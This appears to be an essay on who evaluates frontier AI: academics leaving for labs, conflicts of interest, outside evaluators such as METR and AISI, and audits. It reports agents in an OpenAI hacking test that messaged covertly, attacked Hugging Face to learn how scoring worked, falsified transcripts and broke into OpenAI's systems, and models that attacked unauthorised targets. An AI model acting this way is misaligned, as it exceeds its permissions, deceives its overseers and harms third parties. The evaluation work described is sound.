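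The number of posts may matter as much as the pay. Johns Hopkins University is spending $2 billion over five years on an institute for data science and AI, with 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new tenure-track professors. Hopkins received hundreds of applications for the professorships, according to Sternlicht. The applications show that many people still want academic jobs, though they don't guarantee the quality of the applicants.

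Sanders and Schneier also want tenure committees to give credit for advising governments, maintaining public software and helping non-profits. This would help evaluators in particular, because someone who spends a year building a test for a government institute may publish few papers. The change would cost little, but committees would have to judge work that they can't always see. The two also want universities to protect researchers from corporate and political interference, which is harder for universities that have lost federal funding.

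### The case for staying outside

Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, explain their decision not to join the labs by arguing that AI expertise brings power and is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower" as their friends and colleagues leave universities. They say those who leave take with them knowledge that society needs to govern AI.

This argument gives society a good reason to keep experts outside industry, but any particular expert has less reason to stay, because one professor's departure barely changes the total number outside and the professor may gain a great deal by leaving. That is a reason to change the rewards, as Sanders and Schneier propose, instead of relying on conscience.

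Some experts also join a company to work on safety, as Anca Dragan did. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum essay, lists tests of dangerous capabilities among the research that benefits from a lab's models and computing. Tiku reports that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won his field's most prestigious award in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

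### Divided loyalties and recusal

Borrowed company staff may favour their employer. Much of their pay comes as restricted stock units, shares that the company promises now and hands over in instalments ("vests") if the employee stays. The Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that Tech Force members could generally keep vesting while they worked for the government. The law bans outside pay for government work only where the two have "an intentional, direct link". In the department's example, the company granted the shares before anyone discussed Tech Force and would have let them vest during other kinds of leave, so they were payment for earlier work.

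*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes a lawyer at an ethics watchdog who said that such recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer". OPM replies that nearly anyone worth recruiting from the private sector has deferred stock, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. Both points are fair. The shares may be a reward for past work, but their value still depends on how well the company does while their owner is in government, and employees can't sell shares that haven't vested.

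The Department of Justice assumed that members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company, and that they would work on specific technical projects and not make policy. Both assumptions suit a Google engineer updating a tax system, but they fit an evaluator badly. Recusal would stop a Google engineer working as an evaluator from testing Gemini, the model he or she probably knows best. A strict ethics office might also rule out rivals' models, since a bad result for OpenAI could be good for Google. The engineer could still build test software and train colleagues, which would be valuable to a short-staffed institute.

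Recusal affects small teams the most. If two members of a team of five came from the same company, only three could test its models. LawAI also warns that uncertainty about conflict-of-interest rules could deter senior engineers, who have the most stock at stake.

### Secrecy and recruitment

Confidentiality can prevent people from using what they learned. A professor back from a company may know that a published explanation of a model's behaviour is wrong and be unable to say why. The problem is smaller for general skills, such as running a test with thousands of agents or noticing that a model has found the answers to a test. Employers could reduce the problem by listing the confidential topics before the posting starts and setting an end date for each restriction. Many details of a model matter much less to competitors once the company has replaced it.

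Small institutes also risk training people for the companies. The UK institute's careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director, although people leave for many reasons. People also move from companies to institutes, and an AISI advert mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute can cope with high turnover if experienced people keep arriving, but if several members of one specialist team leave together, it may have to stop a line of testing.

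The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want would also deter some recruits. If an institute tests every leading developer, the wait could bar its evaluators from most of their obvious next employers. If the wait is unpaid, an evaluator with a job offer of £300,000 a year loses £150,000 over six months, and good candidates may refuse to join the institute. If the institute pays, ten people on six months' leave cost as much as five researchers for a year.

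A cheaper option is for an institute to publish which company each evaluator came from, whether they can return to a job there, and roughly how much of its stock they hold. Some candidates would dislike revealing their finances, though reporting stock in broad ranges would make this easier to accept. The institute would still need someone without the same ties to check the most important results.

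## Who evaluates frontier systems now, and what universities can still do

Non-profits, government institutes and private companies now run the most demanding outside tests of frontier systems. Some of them test models before release or with the safeguards switched off, which hardly any university group can do. These organizations make up for part of what universities have lost and also do work that universities never did. They need the developers' permission for most of that work, while a university team with an ordinary account and a few thousand dollars can still run useful tests and publish whatever it finds.

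Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### The main outside evaluators

| Evaluator | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and the UK institute, plus free tokens from developers | Unreleased models and private records, if the developer agrees | The developer may remove confidential details |
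| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards, if the developer agrees | Has published results unfavourable to a developer |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Some unreleased models, and any open-weight model | Publishes some evaluations |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work | Mostly released models | Publishes scores and data |

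METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and checks whether its own results can be trusted. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. It found many cases of cheating but concluded that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A professor using the public version of GPT-5 would not have had the model's full reasoning or OpenAI's answers to the checklist.

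The British government set up AISI in 2023. Within about two years it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has shown that it can publish bad news about a developer that cooperates with it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes hacking exercises that AISI gave the model before its public release. A language model simulated everything outside the agent, so no command reached a real computer. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

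In its best-known solo report, from September 2025, CAISI criticised the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because those models are open-weight, a university could have run many of the same tests.

Epoch AI's independence came into question over FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch had agreed not to disclose the company's involvement until around the launch of the o3 model in December 2024. Readers who saw OpenAI's early scores on the benchmark therefore didn't know the company had funded it.

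### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited.

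About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation that METR and OpenAI agreed to on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, started at OpenAI's offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

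OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents had done and their reasoning at each step. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the material.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected the scoring software to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to get around.

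METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but they matter because transcripts are often the main evidence in evaluating agents.

The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them everything by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check on missing transcripts, though it depends on the copy of the message board being complete. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained control of a system running the software that hosted the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out.

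About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't give the model the same task with different instructions to see whether it would attack again.

The agreement also limited METR to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked it to add. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been similar incidents, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report describes what happened before and after the attack. METR didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

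OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

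By the standards set out earlier, this investigation was only partly independent, because OpenAI set the dates, helped choose the questions and could edit the result. It still produced a detailed and embarrassing account of the company's failure to contain its agents. The findings about what the agents did deserve a lot of trust, but inferences from what the account leaves out call for more caution.

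Three academics could have done the same work if OpenAI had invited them. They would have needed to be free on the day of the agreement and twice more in August, and to have enough experience with agents to do useful work in six days. Without the free credits, they would also have needed about $400,000, which is 12 times the $33,600 budget for a hacking test of ten models.

METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder reported that, shortly before this investigation, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. A company that had agreed to this in advance would find it harder to keep investigators away from an awkward incident.

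### The UK's hardest hacking test

AISI's test network Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it at a median cost of $168. AISI built the network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The builders deliberately left out the kind of weak path that earlier networks contained for models to find.

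*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each agent started on a networked computer without a login. It had to take control of the research department's Windows machines and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no other instructions. The agents ran experiments, wrote and repaired their own tools, and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks.

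*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its finished runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. After 12 successes out of 12, an evaluator can be reasonably confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker, because its unfinished runs might have ended in failure.

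The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company in several ways. Zorz lists the main ones:

- Nobody was watching for attacks or responding to alarms, although software on the machines offered some automatic protection.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.
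- A mistake in the router's settings let agents pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the stage of breaking into its outer machines.

The router mistake is the most serious because it left an accidental weakness in a network that had no planted ones. AISI can't say how often the models would have succeeded without it. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

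Irregular, a private security company, found a similar jump with different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard tasks from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. Two evaluators reaching the same conclusion by different methods is better evidence than one evaluator repeating its own test. But both sets of results are for OpenAI's models, and AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

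The computing cost about $2,000 for 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, which a university could have afforded. But AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, about a week before launch, with its hacking safeguards off. A university team would have had to wait for the public version, whose safeguards might have blocked the attack.

Few universities could have built the network either. A professor would have needed five months of work and partners as knowledgeable as SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. A good academic security group might manage it with a large grant, particularly if AISI shared the design in confidence.

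Such tests can also go badly wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. For several weeks, one of the few bodies able to run these tests was not running the most dangerous ones. A university with a weaker security team might have taken longer to recover or decided that the legal risk was too great.

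### Access for the American government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

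Thirty days would be enough for serious testing and is far longer than the four days AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra. But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good the government's tests are, or whether a company delayed a model because of a test result or political pressure. The framework may make models safer, but it gives other researchers no results to check or build on.

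### What university groups did in 2025 and 2026

University researchers led one of the most informative recent tests of whether AI agents can do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method that they call a shadow evaluation:

1. They found two research papers that the authors had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public.
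2. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of API credits, access to chips and the open web.
3. The agent ran its own experiments and wrote a paper.
4. The original authors graded it as they would a conference submission.

The answers weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring two and one out of six overall. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. The agents spent less than half of their API credits.

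Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The first runs used Claude Opus 4.8. To check whether the choice of model and software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and it failed in much the same way. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the result describes models as they were in the summer of 2026, but anyone with another unpublished paper can run the test again.

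The study was a collaboration between researchers at universities and elsewhere. Its core team of five is at Princeton, 11 of its 24 authors have a university affiliation, and six work at AISI. The companies contributed only what an ordinary customer could get. The hardest things to find were unpublished research and experts willing to spend days judging an agent's attempt at it, and universities have plenty of both.

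The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led from Stanford, needs little computing power. Its researchers score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including the training data and compute. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the participating companies. IBM scored 95, which suggests that commercial secrecy doesn't have to prevent disclosure, although IBM doesn't build frontier models and may have less to hide.

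Outside research has occasionally changed what companies do. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the public API to recover the last layer of weights of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as researchers from ETH Zurich and other universities, so academics deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI also extended its safe harbor after seeing a draft by Longpre and colleagues, which was a more purely academic success. In both cases, companies changed their rules for outsiders, not the behaviour of their models.

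### What a university can do alone

The table sets common types of evaluation against the four requirements. "Alone" includes the use of public grants and public computers.

| Evaluation | People | Computing | Access | Independence | Can a university do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark on a released model | Small team | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Public API | High | Alone |
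| Shadow evaluation | Authors of unpublished papers | $3,000 of credits per paper, plus chips | Public API | High | Alone |
| Scoring companies' disclosures | Careful readers | Almost none | Public documents | High | Alone |
| Studying an open-weight model's internals | Machine learning specialists | Up to $69,000 a month | Downloaded weights | High | Alone |
| Hacking test without safeguards | Security specialists, for months | Hundreds of dollars a run | Special version of the model | Company can end access | With structured access |
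| Studying a closed model's internals | Machine learning specialists | Mostly the company's | Special research API | Company can end access | With structured access |
| Testing before release | Staff free at short notice | Similar to tests after release | Unreleased model | Company sets the timing | Not at present |
| Investigating an incident | Experts on agents | About $400,000 in METR's case | Private records and staff | Company may edit the report | Not at present |
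| Auditing a company | Experts in security and governance as well as AI | Varies | Records and interviews | Depends on the contract | Not at present |

What a university can do usually depends on its access. It needs no special permission for the work in the first four rows, and it can publish freely. Further down the table, the evaluator learns more about the company but has less control over the work. A professor who moves to METR or AISI therefore gives up some freedom to gain access.

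The last three rows could still open to academics. A company could at any time invite a university team to test an unreleased model, and the European Commission can already appoint academics to its evaluations.

### Whether AI agents help small teams keep up

Three people could not have read METR's evidence in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each were one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 1,300 of them at 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them instead, and says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without such help.

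The agents were not very reliable, though. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

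GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, providing about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A team could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat the work. If the material is too confidential to send to a rival company, the team could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

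METR's experience fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. Agents can take over much of the engineering in an evaluation, but people still have to decide what to test and whether the answer makes sense. This limits how much time a small team can save. Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluation takes 70 days of engineering and 30 days of judgement. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the evaluation takes 37 days, and the team can do 2.7 times as many. If developers meanwhile release three times as many models, the team falls slightly further behind.

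Faster releases are a much bigger problem for hard new tests than for existing ones, which agents can run on a new model with little supervision. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, about as long as AISI took to build Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. A test that a model passes every time can't measure how much better the next model is, so AISI has to start building another.

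Universities should probably choose questions whose answers stay useful after a model is replaced. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol loses most of its value within months, whereas a method such as the shadow evaluation works on any later model.

### Professional auditors

Other industries don't rely on professors for routine inspections. Listed companies pay accounting firms to check their books, and Brundage and colleagues want something similar for frontier developers. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

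Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level. They recommend that level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. Even METR's investigators at OpenAI, who went deeper than most outsiders ever have, couldn't search the company's systems themselves and had to request data from it.

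Auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. Insurers and government buyers could create demand by requiring audits before they cover a developer or buy from it.

The main objection is that the plan needs many more skilled people than there are now. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that expanding quickly could lower quality and turn audits into a "checkbox exercise". Audit firms would probably recruit from universities, as METR and AISI do, so a successful auditing profession could worsen the academic shortage for some years.

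Universities could take part without becoming auditors. A chemistry professor might get accredited in one specialty and join a larger firm's team for a few weeks. Academics could work on the unsolved technical problems of the two highest levels, many of which don't require access to a frontier model. They could also review the auditors' published reports, since Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund analysis of how good the audits are. But the public would often see only shortened or redacted versions. A professor could judge from these whether the auditors' methods were sound, but not whether they had missed something in the company's records.
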